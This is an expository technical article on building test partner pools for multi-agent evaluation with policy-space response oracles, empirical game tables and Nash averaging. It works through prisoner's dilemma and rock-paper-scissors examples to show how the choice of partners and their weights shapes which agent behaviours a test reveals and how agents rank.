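# Building test partner pools with policy-space response oracles and empirical games

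## Why the choice of test partners decides what an evaluation finds

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a machine learning method for building a collection of game-playing policies. A policy, or strategy, is a complete rule for how an agent acts in a game, given what it has observed. PSRO repeatedly trains a new policy to do as well as possible against a mixture of the policies already in the collection, then adds it to the collection. It also maintains an empirical game, which is a table of simulation estimates of how each policy scores against each of the others. Researchers developed PSRO to produce strong players, but an evaluator can also use the collection as a partner pool, the set of policies that an agent under test is paired with, whether they cooperate or compete with it.

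Any agent that will deal with other agents needs a pool of test partners, because its results depend on what the others do. The evaluator wants the pool to have good coverage, meaning that it contains the partners that would bring out the agent's different behaviours. A pool that produces strong players may not have good coverage. It is also unclear whether a pool keeps its coverage when the evaluator weights its members by the usual methods, which are a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table and α-Rank, a ranking method from evolutionary game theory.

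### One agent and three partners

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Suppose a match lasts ten rounds and the score is the mean payoff per round. The agent under test is Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

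Tit for Tat scores 2.0 per round with a partner that always cooperates or with a copy of itself. With a partner that always defects, it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, so it scores 0.9 per round. Its average across the three partners is 1.63 if they have equal weight, and 2.0 if the defector is left out of the pool. If it meets the defector in eight matches out of ten and each of the others in one, the average is 1.12. Its worst score is 0.9 whenever the pool includes the defector, regardless of how often they meet, and 2.0 otherwise.

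We can measure a pool's coverage here by counting the distinct behaviours it elicits from the agent. Tit for Tat always cooperates with two of the partners and retaliates only against the defector. A pool without the defector elicits only one of these two behaviours, however its remaining members are weighted.

### The terms, in two small games

The definitions below follow Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the field. A payoff is what a player earns from a given combination of strategies, one for each player. A best response is a strategy that earns the most possible against a given partner or mixture of partners. Regret is the amount a player could gain by switching to its best response while the others stay as they are:

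regret of player i = max over s′ of u_i(s′, others) − u_i(own strategy, others)

where u_i is the player's expected payoff and s′ runs over all its strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly randomised, at which every player's regret is zero.

Rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is the other's loss. The best response to rock is paper. A player who picks each move with probability one third earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does, and the game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to do this. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy's exploitability is the average amount a best-responding opponent wins against it. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to always play paper. Paper wins half the rounds and loses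 a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 per round.

The prisoner's dilemma is a general-sum game, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. In a single round, defection is the best response to either move. It earns 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so a cooperator always has a regret of 1. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, where each player earns 1, although each would earn 2 if both cooperated.

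Li and Wellman (2024) point out in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that distance from equilibrium may be a sufficient measure of quality in two-player zero-sum games, because all equilibria there are equally good and interchangeable. General-sum games have no comparable outside measure. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in social dilemmas, starts from this problem, since an agent's performance has meaning only relative to some population of other agents.

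### The empirical game

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma offers two choices. Ten rounds offer far more, since a deterministic policy has to fix a move after each of 349,525 possible histories. No evaluator can list all such policies, let alone those for poker or a market. An empirical game gets round this by treating a handful of whole policies as the available choices. For poker, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, give the example of a game whose "moves" are entire styles of play, such as aggressive, tight and passive. The analyst simulates every pairing and records the mean payoffs. For the three policies above, the table of the row policy's mean payoff per round looks like this:

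| | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Always Defect | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Tit for Tat | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

These policies involve no chance, so one simulated match fills each cell exactly. Usually the entries are noisy averages. In their running example, Wellman and colleagues simulate three bidders in a series of three auctions, where each bidder offers 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the value the next item would add to its holdings. They ran each distinct combination of policies 10,000 times. Bidding 30 per cent earns the most against two rivals who do the same (51.5, compared with 44.2 for bidding 50 per cent). Against two rivals who bid 70 per cent, the best choice is 50 per cent, which earns 29.9. Three bidders with three policies give 27 combinations, or ten if the bidders are interchangeable, and the number climbs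 steeply with more players and policies.

Once the table exists, an analyst can solve it like any other game. The equilibria of the table above include one where both players always defect and one where both play Tit for Tat. Choosing between equilibria is a separate problem in general-sum games. The table also omits policies that could score higher. For example, a policy that plays Tit for Tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth scores 2.1 against Tit for Tat, more than any listed policy does. Mutual Tit for Tat is therefore an equilibrium among the three listed policies but not in the full ten-round game. PSRO searches for such missing responses.

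### Members, weights and the reported score

An evaluator has to decide which partners enter the pool, how much weight each gets, and whether to report the average score or the worst. In the table, each of these choices can reverse the ranking. With equal weights, Always Defect averages 1.73 and Tit for Tat averages 1.63. Always Defect leads only because it exploits Always Cooperate. Without that partner, Tit for Tat wins, 1.45 to 1.10. Tit for Tat also wins, by about 1.73 to 1.60, if all three partners stay and a duplicate of Tit for Tat joins them with equal weight. On the worst score over the original three, Always Defect is ahead again, 1.0 to 0.9.

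How well Tit for Tat ranks has depended on which strategies it plays against. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament* (2025) recounts that each entry played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and that average payoff determined the ranking. Tit for Tat won the first tournament, with 14 entries, and the second, with 63. In *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) drew random pools of between 3 and 195 strategies from a software library and ran 45,686 tournaments, some with noise or an uncertain end. Tit for Tat's median rank in standard tournaments was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is first place and 1 is last. *A new preprint* (2025) describes a later tournament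 with every available strategy, in which the best entry from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th. Reinforcement learning had produced almost all of the fifteen strategies above it.

The larger pool did not necessarily find the better players. Glynatsi and Knight note that most of their top-ranked strategies had been trained against this same library, so they were expected to do well in it. Still, the top fifteen strategies in standard tournaments all had median ranks of about 0.075 or better across different draws of opponents. Redrawing a pool from one library apparently changes a ranking less than bringing in partners from elsewhere would.

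Newer evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *SocialGym* (2026) ranks models across 18 competitive games with Elo ratings, which predict the chance of winning from the difference between two players' ratings. It compares each model's actual share of wins against stronger, similar and weaker opponents with the predicted share, and finds that the ratings depend little on which opponents a model faced. This weighs against the toy example. But the comparison groups opponents by strength, so it could miss a cycle among models of similar rating, and it cannot detect the effect of a kind of partner that none of the models resembles.

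A plain average over test partners weights them equally, and this choice is easy to overlook. The "Mean" score in *CoopEval* averages over all pairings, which assumes that every tested model is equally common in the population. Li and Wellman call equal weights questionable because potential counterparts are not equally relevant. As an alternative, they discuss measuring an agent's regret when the others play a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game. This gives obviously flawed opponents little weight, on the ground that an agent is less likely to meet them. They add that an evaluator who has reason to expect opponents with particular flaws should build that expectation into the measure.

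*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) shows how much a program's ranking can change with its opponents. In this annual contest, six programs run competing computer manufacturers over a simulated year. TacTex won the 2005 final with an average profit of 4.74 million dollars. Jordan and colleagues computed an equilibrium mix of three programs from 2006 and measured what a player would gain or lose by switching from that mix to each of eleven programs. The 2005 TacTex came last, with a loss of 5.96 million. The 2005 version of PhantAgent, which had gone out in the semi-finals with an average of −6.64 million, lost only 1.51 million. The weights on the opponents explain only part of this change, because the opponents were also a year newer, the rules had changed slightly, and the archived TacTex could not learn from one game to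 the next as it had in the tournament.

The clearest data on the choice between average and worst results come from rock-paper-scissors. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) assembled 43 hand-written programs, most of them old competition entries, to play matches of 1,000 rounds. They scored each program by its average return against a randomly drawn member of the population and by its largest average loss to any single member. Among the ten programs with the best combined score, Phasenbott has the third-highest average, 232 points per match, but also the largest worst-case loss, 112. A player that moves uniformly at random loses almost nothing to anyone, but it averages zero because it gains nothing even against a program that always plays rock. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that neither measure is generally sufficient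 alone.

An agent's worst result against a pool also reflects only the damage that the pool's members can do. When the same researchers trained fresh learning agents against each of the 43 programs, the agents won 420 points per match on average, whereas the most damaging program in the pool won 316. The pool's figure was therefore about a quarter lower than the damage a dedicated opponent could do. Worst-case scores are open to a different objection in general-sum games, where a partner whose only aim is to minimise the agent's payoff disregards its own interests. Wellman and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect this of most partners outside zero-sum games.

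### Origins, and a second use

PSRO joins two lines of work. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) studied a robot that must cross a building while an adversary places sensors to watch it. Its double oracle algorithm solves a small version of the game, adds each side's best response to that solution as a new strategy, and repeats. The paper proved that the algorithm ends at an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games. With 328 possible sensor placements, it took 8.4 seconds, compared with 104.2 seconds for solving the whole game at once. The other line is empirical game-theoretic analysis, which studies games through simulated payoff tables. An early table of this kind appeared in William Walsh's 2001 dissertation on bidding in supply chains, and *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, 2006) gave the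 approach its name. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) combined the two lines as PSRO. PSRO replaces exact best responses with policies from deep reinforcement learning, and it allows any rule, Nash equilibrium or otherwise, to set the weights of the mixture that each new policy trains against.

Oracle methods were developed to discover strategies and to train policies that hold up against many different opponents. Using the resulting collection as a test set needs a separate justification, because the search can save time by skipping strategies that a test should include. McMahan and colleagues expected their algorithm to save time by never considering many strategies, such as paths that take the robot far out of its way, but someone testing a sensor layout might want to see how it copes with a robot that wanders.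 Lanctot and colleagues noted that policies trained as responses to equilibrium strategies may fail to generalise to parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches, so they gave every policy in the mixture some minimum probability. This ensures that existing policies are still used, but it doesn't add partners that the search never produced.

An argument for equilibrium weights in testing predates PSRO. Jordan and colleagues held that, all else equal, combinations of strategies close to equilibrium are a more plausible background for experiments, since no participant has much reason to abandon them. They called this at best a starting point, because a new strategy can change which combinations are stable. Their pool also consisted of programs that independent teams had written for a competition, so its variety did not depend on the equilibrium calculation. In PSRO, the same kind of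 calculation can determine both which partners are created and how much weight each one gets.

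## How the response loop builds a pool

PSRO has two parts, weighting the pool and training new policies. Both affect which partners an evaluator gets, but some partners stay out of the pool no matter the settings.

### The loop, step by step

Let Π_i be player i's pool, U the payoff table and σ_i the weights on the policies in Π_i. The subscript −i means every player except i, so σ_−i is the mixture of partners that player i faces. The steps follow Lanctot and colleagues, and the stopping test comes from *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024).

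1. Give each player i a pool Π_i with at least one policy in it.
2. Simulate every combination of policies that is missing from U, and record each player's mean payoff.
3. Compute the weights σ_i for each player from U.
4. For each player i, train a policy π′_i to earn as much as possible on average against random draws from σ_−i.
5. If no π′_i earns more against σ_−i than the mixture σ_i does, stop. Otherwise, add each π′_i to Π_i and return to step 2.

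In step 1, Lanctot and colleagues start with a single policy that moves at random. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer note in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a designer with expert knowledge or recordings of past play can start from other policies. Step 1 is the only step in which a person picks partners directly.

The simulations in step 2 take much more computation as the pools grow. If two players have ten policies each, one new policy per player adds 21 pairings to the table. With three players, the same step adds 331 combinations. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) avoids the table by learning the weights and the new response together. It reports a 50-fold speed-up, with exploitability similar to that of earlier PSRO methods on two small poker games. However, an evaluator who skips the table also loses its record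 of how each partner fares against every other.

The meta-strategy solver is the rule that turns the table into weights in step 3, usually by computing a Nash equilibrium. The oracle is the procedure that produces the new policy in step 4. The partners' policies stay fixed while the oracle runs, so the new policy faces an environment that doesn't change, and ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning can train it. Each episode (one complete play of the game) starts with a fresh draw of partners. The new policy isn't told which partners it has drawn, though it may be able to infer this from their moves.

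In large games, step 5 can't be carried out exactly. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two common substitutes: stopping after a fixed number of rounds, or stopping once the estimated regret is small. The estimate is only a lower bound, because training may have missed a better response. The survey uses an existing term for the result, a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium, meaning one that has not been refuted with the available computing power.

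### Older methods as choices of weights

Several older learning methods are the same loop with a different rule in step 3. Suppose that the pool contains three policies and a fourth is in training. Lanctot and colleagues describe each method by the weights that it puts on the other player's policies:

| Method | Oldest policy | Second policy | Newest policy | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
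| Iterated best response | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fictitious play | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Independent learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Double oracle (two players) | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | 0 |

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the Nash equilibrium weights of the payoff table.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the rule matters. Starting from rock, iterated best response produces paper, then scissors, then rock again, and repeats this cycle forever. Fictitious play weights all past responses equally. After rock and paper, its next response is paper again, because paper earns 0.5 against an even mixture of the two while scissors earns 0. It adds scissors only after the pool contains at least one duplicate of paper. A tester who later weights every member equally would count paper twice. Double oracle stops after adding each move once.

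Cycles of this kind were a familiar problem in research on co-evolution, where several populations evolve against each other. Bighashdel and colleagues recount that populations would lose a trait once it stopped being useful, then need it again later. Researchers responded by keeping archives of earlier strategies. One such method, Nash memory, dates from 2003 and computes an equilibrium among the strategies found so far. PSRO's pool also preserves earlier strategies, since the loop never deletes a member.

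Independent learning keeps no archive, so each player trains only against the other's current behaviour. The two can adapt so closely to each other that neither plays well with anyone else. Lanctot and colleagues measured this in a laser-tag game by repeating the same training with different random seeds. On a small map, players from the same run had a combined score of 30.4, while players from different runs scored 20.0, a drop of 34 per cent. On the largest of the three maps, the drop was 72 per cent. With a parallel approximation of PSRO, the drops on those maps were 5.5 and 15 per cent. An apple-gathering game that needed no coordination showed almost no drop under either method. So where coordination matters, a partner from independent learning may not represent partners in general well.

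Researchers are still finding new solvers. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a solver's code and the system keeps versions that lower exploitability. They compared the resulting solver and a simplified version of it with five standard solvers, and both ranked in the top three on all 18 games. Their setup also allowed one rule for setting the weights used to train new policies and another for the weights used to measure the finished pool. Separate rules brought no benefit in that setup, and the simplified solver uses the same rule for both. But an evaluator's goal is different from the low exploitability they sought, and an evaluator can build a pool with one set of weights and score agents with another.

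### What the guarantee covers

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, the loop stops after finitely many rounds if every step is exact, and its final weights are a Nash equilibrium of the full game. Exact means that the table holds true expected payoffs, the solver returns a Nash equilibrium of the table, and the oracle returns a deterministic best response.

In any round, σ is an equilibrium of the table, so no policy already in Π_i earns more against σ_−i than σ_i does. If π′_i does earn more, it must be new to the pool. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so this can happen only finitely many times, and eventually neither player's response earns more. Because each response is the best available in the full game, no policy of any kind would then earn either player more, so both have zero regret.

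The oracle can skip randomised policies because a randomised policy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of deterministic policies, and at least one of those policies does as well.

This argument doesn't require a zero-sum game, and Albrecht and colleagues give it for finite games in general. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses the final mixture is also guaranteed at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent, including opponents that never entered the pool. An equilibrium doesn't guarantee this in other games.

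The guarantee still holds approximately when responses are inexact. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves that if each response is within ε of the best, double oracle ends at a point where neither player can gain more than ε. McMahan and colleagues showed that the best responses in each round give upper and lower bounds on the value of the game, so a user can stop early and know the largest possible error. With learned responses, there is usually no such ε to rely on. Albrecht and colleagues say that exact payoffs and exact responses are unlikely in practice. Zhang and Sandholm prove that the number of rounds, though finite, can be exponential in the size of the game's description.

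For a tester, the theorem's main limitation is that it concerns only the regret of the final mixture, so it would hold even for a pool that leaves out most of the game's distinct behaviours. In the robot problem with 328 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues' algorithm finished after 47 rounds. Each round adds at most one placement, so roughly 280 never entered the pool, and any of them might have changed the robot's behaviour.

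The usual measure of a pool's quality has the same limitation. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the pool's members can reach. Once some mixture of the members is an equilibrium, the measure is zero, and adding partners can't improve it.

### A weak partner that never enters

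Coverage here means what it meant for Tit for Tat, the share of an agent's distinct behaviours that the pool brings out. Take rock-paper-scissors and add a fourth move, W, which loses to the other three and ties with itself. Both players have the same options, so one shared pool is enough. The loop starts from rock:

| Round | Pool | Equilibrium weights | Payoffs of rock, paper, scissors and W against the mixture | Policy added |
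|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock 1 | 0, 1, −1, −1 | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper 1 | −1, 0, 1, −1 | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | 0, 0, 0, −1 | None |

The loop stops in round 3 with a mixture that no opponent can exploit, and W is not in the pool. Exploitability is 1 in the first two rounds and drops to 0 in the third. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, exploitability rises until the last round in some games.

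Changing the solver would not have added W to the pool. Suppose the partner plays W with probability w. The payoffs to rock, paper and scissors then average w, because their results against one another cancel out and each of them beats W. W itself earns w − 1. Against any mixture, at least one of the three therefore earns at least a full point more than W, so an exact oracle never returns W.

Now suppose that the agent under test plays matches of 100 rounds, and that each partner repeats a single move. The agent picks rock, paper or scissors at random until it sees a W, then plays W for the rest of the match. It averages zero against each of the three partners in the pool, as an equilibrium player would, so it passes the test however the evaluator weights them. Adding a partner that always plays W would reveal the agent's flaw. The agent would win the first round and tie the other 99, whereas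 an equilibrium player would win all 100. That partner can't beat the agent, but an opponent that opens with W and then switches to rock would beat it by 98 points.

Some variants of the loop are designed for more variety. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) introduced one that trains each policy with positive equilibrium weight against only the members of the mixture that it beats or ties with. This is meant to produce many specialists, each good at exploiting particular opponents. W exploits nobody, so this variant leaves it out of the pool too.

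*ZSC-Eval* (2023) is a toolkit for testing how agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. It instead selects, from a set of candidates, the partners whose best responses differ most from one another, on the grounds that a capable agent should be able to produce all of these responses. The selection doesn't depend on how strong the partners are. But it would probably pass over W as well, because rock, paper and scissors all beat W, and the other three partners already call for each of those moves.

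Bighashdel and colleagues describe other methods that reward a new policy both for its payoff and for behaving differently from the pool. A bonus for difference could bring in W in round 3 if it were worth more than the one point that W gives up. The designer would then have to decide how much payoff to give up for a given amount of difference, and the equilibrium theorem does not help with that choice.

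The simplest remedy is to include W from the start. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which the starting policy determines what the final pool contains. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, if both pools begin with defection, the best response is already present, so the loop stops at once and neither pool ever contains a cooperator. If both pools begin with cooperation, the loop adds defection and then stops with both moves in each pool. The equilibrium is the same in both cases, but an evaluator can see how an agent treats a cooperating partner only if the pools began with cooperation.

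The omission of W also matters for how people describe these pools. *COvolve* (2026) applies the loop to policies and environments that language models write, and describes the outcome as a diverse and robust population. Under its assumptions, the theorem supports "robust" for the final mixture, but it supports "diverse" only in the narrow sense that the pool contains enough policies to form an equilibrium.

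### Why use the loop to find partners

A hand-made list has the opposite weakness, because a designer can easily think of a partner that always loses but may miss a strong one that nobody has tried. The loop can fill this gap, as in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. If the loop starts with Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat, and the solver picks the equilibrium in which both players use Tit for Tat, the loop can add the response that the original table lacked, Tit for Tat with a defection in the tenth round. If the solver next picks the equilibrium in which both players use this new policy, they earn 1.9 each, and a policy that defects from the ninth round onwards earns 2.0 against it. The next response defects from the eighth round, and so on towards the start of the match. These late defectors, none of which was on the original list, are useful test partners because they show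 whether an agent keeps cooperating after its partner has stopped.

In the same example, the result depends on which equilibrium the solver picks. If it had picked mutual defection at the start, no response would have earned more, and the loop would have stopped without adding anything to the pool.

The evaluator can also record why each partner was added, by noting the mixture that the policy trained against and how much more the policy earned than that mixture did. In the example, the first late defector is in the pool because it gains 0.1 per round against Tit for Tat. A reviewer can check this figure with fresh simulations, which is harder to do for a designer's judgment that a partner is worth including. The check matters when the oracle is a learning algorithm, because a training run can fail and produce a policy that gains nothing. The recorded reason for including that policy would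 then be false, though the policy might still be useful as a partner.

An evaluator can resume the search when the agents change. The new agent joins the pool, and only its pairings need simulating because the old payoffs remain valid. Adding an agent this way can also expose the one that responds badly to W. In the earlier test, every member of the pool was a response to other members, so the search never targeted that agent. If the evaluator adds it to the pool, puts all the weight on it and lets the oracle search over every policy for the 100-round match, an exact best response opens with W and wins by 98 points. A learning algorithm could still miss this response, because the opening move loses a point before it brings any gain. And if the solver gives the agent little or no weight, the oracle gains little or nothing by exploiting its flaws.

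## Weighting partners by a Nash equilibrium of the pool

When the response loop stops, the evaluator has a pool of partners, a payoff table and the equilibrium probabilities from the last round. Those probabilities can serve as test weights, and the agent's score is then its average payoff against partners drawn from the equilibrium. Researchers have studied this scoring method separately from PSRO, mainly because duplicate and easy opponents should not distort it. Coverage still means the number of distinct agent behaviours the test brings out, but here a partner contributes to coverage only if it has nonzero weight in the score.

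### How Nash averaging works

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues introduced the method under the name Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). It applies to two-player zero-sum games. Let U_ij be agent i's mean payoff against agent j, with both players choosing from the same list of agents. The evaluator solves this table as a game, takes the equilibrium weights p*, and gives each agent its expected payoff against them:

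Nash average of agent i = Σ_j p*_j × U_ij

If the data are win rates, Balduzzi and colleagues first convert each rate w to its log-odds, log(w / (1 − w)). A 50 per cent win rate then becomes 0, and a 99 per cent win rate becomes about 4.6.

A table can have several equilibria, so the method needs a rule for picking one. Balduzzi and colleagues take the equilibrium with the greatest entropy, −Σ p_j log p_j, which spreads its weight most evenly. This equilibrium is unique because in a two-player zero-sum game the average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, and the average of two different distributions with equal entropy has higher entropy than either.

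Because both players have the same options, the equilibrium mixture earns 0 against itself. No agent in the table can earn more than 0 against it, and every agent with positive weight earns exactly 0. An agent's Nash average is therefore what a player would gain or lose by switching from the mixture to that agent. Jordan and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for the supply-chain programs, and Wellman and colleagues regard the two methods as technically equivalent, apart from the entropy rule. An agent from outside the table can score above 0, and if it does, it is a response the pool lacked.

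Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, trace weighting by a Nash equilibrium to voting theory, where the same equilibrium has been known since the 1960s and is now called maximal lotteries.

### Why copies and easy opponents should not matter

Nash averaging is meant to fix a weakness of plain averages. When many opponents test the same skill, a plain average overweights that skill unless someone notices and prunes the list. Balduzzi and colleagues want a method that makes pruning unnecessary, so that an evaluator can include every available agent and task, limited only by computing time. Such a method needs clone invariance, which means that adding a copy of a strategy leaves all ratings unchanged. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) still gives this property as the reason for using Nash averaging.

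Rock-paper-scissors with rock entered twice shows the difference:

| Agent | Rock | Rock (copy) | Paper | Scissors | Score, equal weights | Score, equilibrium weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always scissors | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |

With equal weights, the agent that always plays paper looks best because the pool contains two rocks, which it beats. The equilibrium gives paper and scissors a weight of 1/3 each and the two rocks 1/6 each, so always playing paper earns 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/3 = 0. The two rocks have identical payoffs against everyone, so any split of their combined 1/3 gives the same scores. The entropy rule splits it evenly.

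Easy opponents get no weight because a player does better without a strategy that loses to the equilibrium mixture. Adding a hundred copies of the move W, which loses to rock, paper and scissors, would not change any strategy's Nash average.

The same method works when agents face tasks instead of one another. One player picks an agent, the other picks a task, and the second player wants the score to be low. A test with a fixed list of partners has this form too, with partners in place of tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which a near-copy of one task reverses a ranking:

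| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 3, variant | Average without variant | Average with variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 88 |

Solving the game on the original three tasks puts about 70 per cent of the weight on task 1 and 30 per cent on task 3. With these weights, A and C tie at 85.06, and B scores 85. Adding the variant does not change the solution, because the variant is slightly easier than task 3 for the equilibrium mixture of A and C. A and C therefore tie in both cases, whereas the averages put A first without the variant and C first with it. The drawback is that task 2 gets no weight, although the scores on it differ by up to 19 points.

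In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tried an equilibrium method on real data from 17 language models and 500 prompts, with one of the models as judge. They added redundant copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model did badly. With 250 copies, the model had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. Their game has three players, two choosing models and one choosing prompts, so it goes beyond the zero-sum case that Balduzzi and colleagues analysed.

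### Where the invariance stops

The zero-sum guarantee can fail when a table has several equilibria that differ in more than how they divide weight among copies. Suppose that agents A and B tie with each other and both beat C and D. Every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium, and the entropy rule gives each of them half the weight. If C loses 0.2 to A and 0.8 to B, its Nash average is −0.5. If D loses 0.6 to both, its Nash average is −0.6, so C ranks above D. If two copies of B are then added, the entropy rule spreads the weight evenly over four entries, and B and its copies hold three quarters of it. C's average drops to −0.65 while D's stays at −0.6, so C now ranks below D.

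Balduzzi and colleagues prove that copying an agent preserves the set of equilibria once the copies' weights are added together. They do not prove that the entropy rule still picks the same equilibrium from that set, and in this example it picks a different one. Liu and colleagues trace the change to ordinary entropy, which treats each copy as a separate option, and propose a replacement that treats similar strategies as partly the same. The original guarantee holds when the equilibrium is unique apart from how weight is divided among copies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

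Exact copies are also rare in a trained pool, because two training runs usually produce policies that are similar but not identical. Suppose the second rock loses only 0.9 to paper instead of 1. It then does at least as well as the original rock against everyone, and the original's weight falls from a sixth to zero. The improved rock has 34 per cent of the weight, so the share of rock-like play hardly changes, but the test no longer includes one of the two partners. Liu and colleagues likewise found that their rankings changed only gradually with near-copies, although the guarantee no longer applied.

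Noise can make identical models look different. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, studied Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. They proved that a developer can gain by submitting the same model several times, because each copy collects its own votes and one may rate higher by chance. Their result concerns Arena's own rating method, but similarly noisy votes would also give identical models different rows in a payoff table, and the clone theorem assumes equal rows.

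### One partner can take all the weight

Balduzzi and colleagues expect the method to work best on a diverse set of agents and tasks, and they do not claim that equilibrium weights give coverage. An evaluator therefore has to build a varied pool first, and then needs to know how much of that variety remains after weighting.

If one policy beats every other policy in the pool, even by a tiny margin, it gets all the weight and the test has a single partner. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, with win rates calculated from their log-odds, X beats Y and Y beats Z about 82 per cent of the time. If Z beats X in 50.5 per cent of games, X and Z each get just under half the weight. If Z wins only 49.5 per cent of those games, X gets all of it. Z is nearly the same opponent in both cases, but in the second it has no effect on anyone's score.

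This also happens with real data. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) treated the eight tasks of AgentBench, a benchmark for language models, as voters that rank 25 models. They then solved a game whose payoffs were the vote margins between models, removed the models that received weight, and repeated the process. A single model took all the weight in each of the first six rounds, starting with GPT-4, and models shared it in the seventh. These models did not play one another, but a pool of partners with the same clear order of strength would give the same weights.

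Giving all the weight to the strongest partner is defensible for ranking, because a player free to choose any partner would choose that one. It is less suitable for finding out how an agent behaves. Tit for Tat, for example, would show only one of its two behaviours with any single partner.

### Different agents get the same score

When the pool contains a cycle, more partners keep a positive weight, but the average score may no longer distinguish the agents. For example, every agent that chooses among rock, paper and scissors averages exactly 0 per round against the uniform mixture of the three.

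The next table again uses 100-round matches in which each partner repeats one move. The random agent picks rock, paper or scissors at random in every round. The flawed agent does the same until it sees a W, then keeps playing W. Entries are expected total payoffs.

| Agent | Rock | Paper | Scissors | W | Equal weights | Equilibrium weights | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −100 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 0 | −100 |
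| Flawed agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Random agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

All three agents score 0 with equilibrium weights, even though the agent that always plays rock loses every round to paper and the random agent can't be exploited. Some agents' scores can still differ in long matches, because an agent that learned its partner's move in the first round and then countered it would score well above 0. But if the pool's mixture were an equilibrium of the whole 100-round game, no agent could score above 0, and the average could separate agents only by how much they lost.

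Balduzzi and colleagues consider such ties correct, since no move in rock-paper-scissors is better than the others. They applied Nash averaging to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, and the human player tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that the collection of games favoured the programs and that no program had yet achieved better-than-human performance.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues interpret similar ties as a loss of information. When they applied Nash averaging to eight Atari-playing programs, four tied for first place and only four of the 54 games received any weight. All nine voting methods they tried ranked Rainbow first. Adding a human and a randomly acting program produced a different four-way tie, again based on four games, only one of them from the original four. On AgentBench, two of the eight tasks received weight. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo tied because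 86.5 per cent of the weight went to the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first.

Both readings can be right. Tied agents perform equally well against a hard mixture of tasks or opponents, but they may behave differently, and an evaluator interested in coverage needs to know how they behave.

### Weak partners count for nothing

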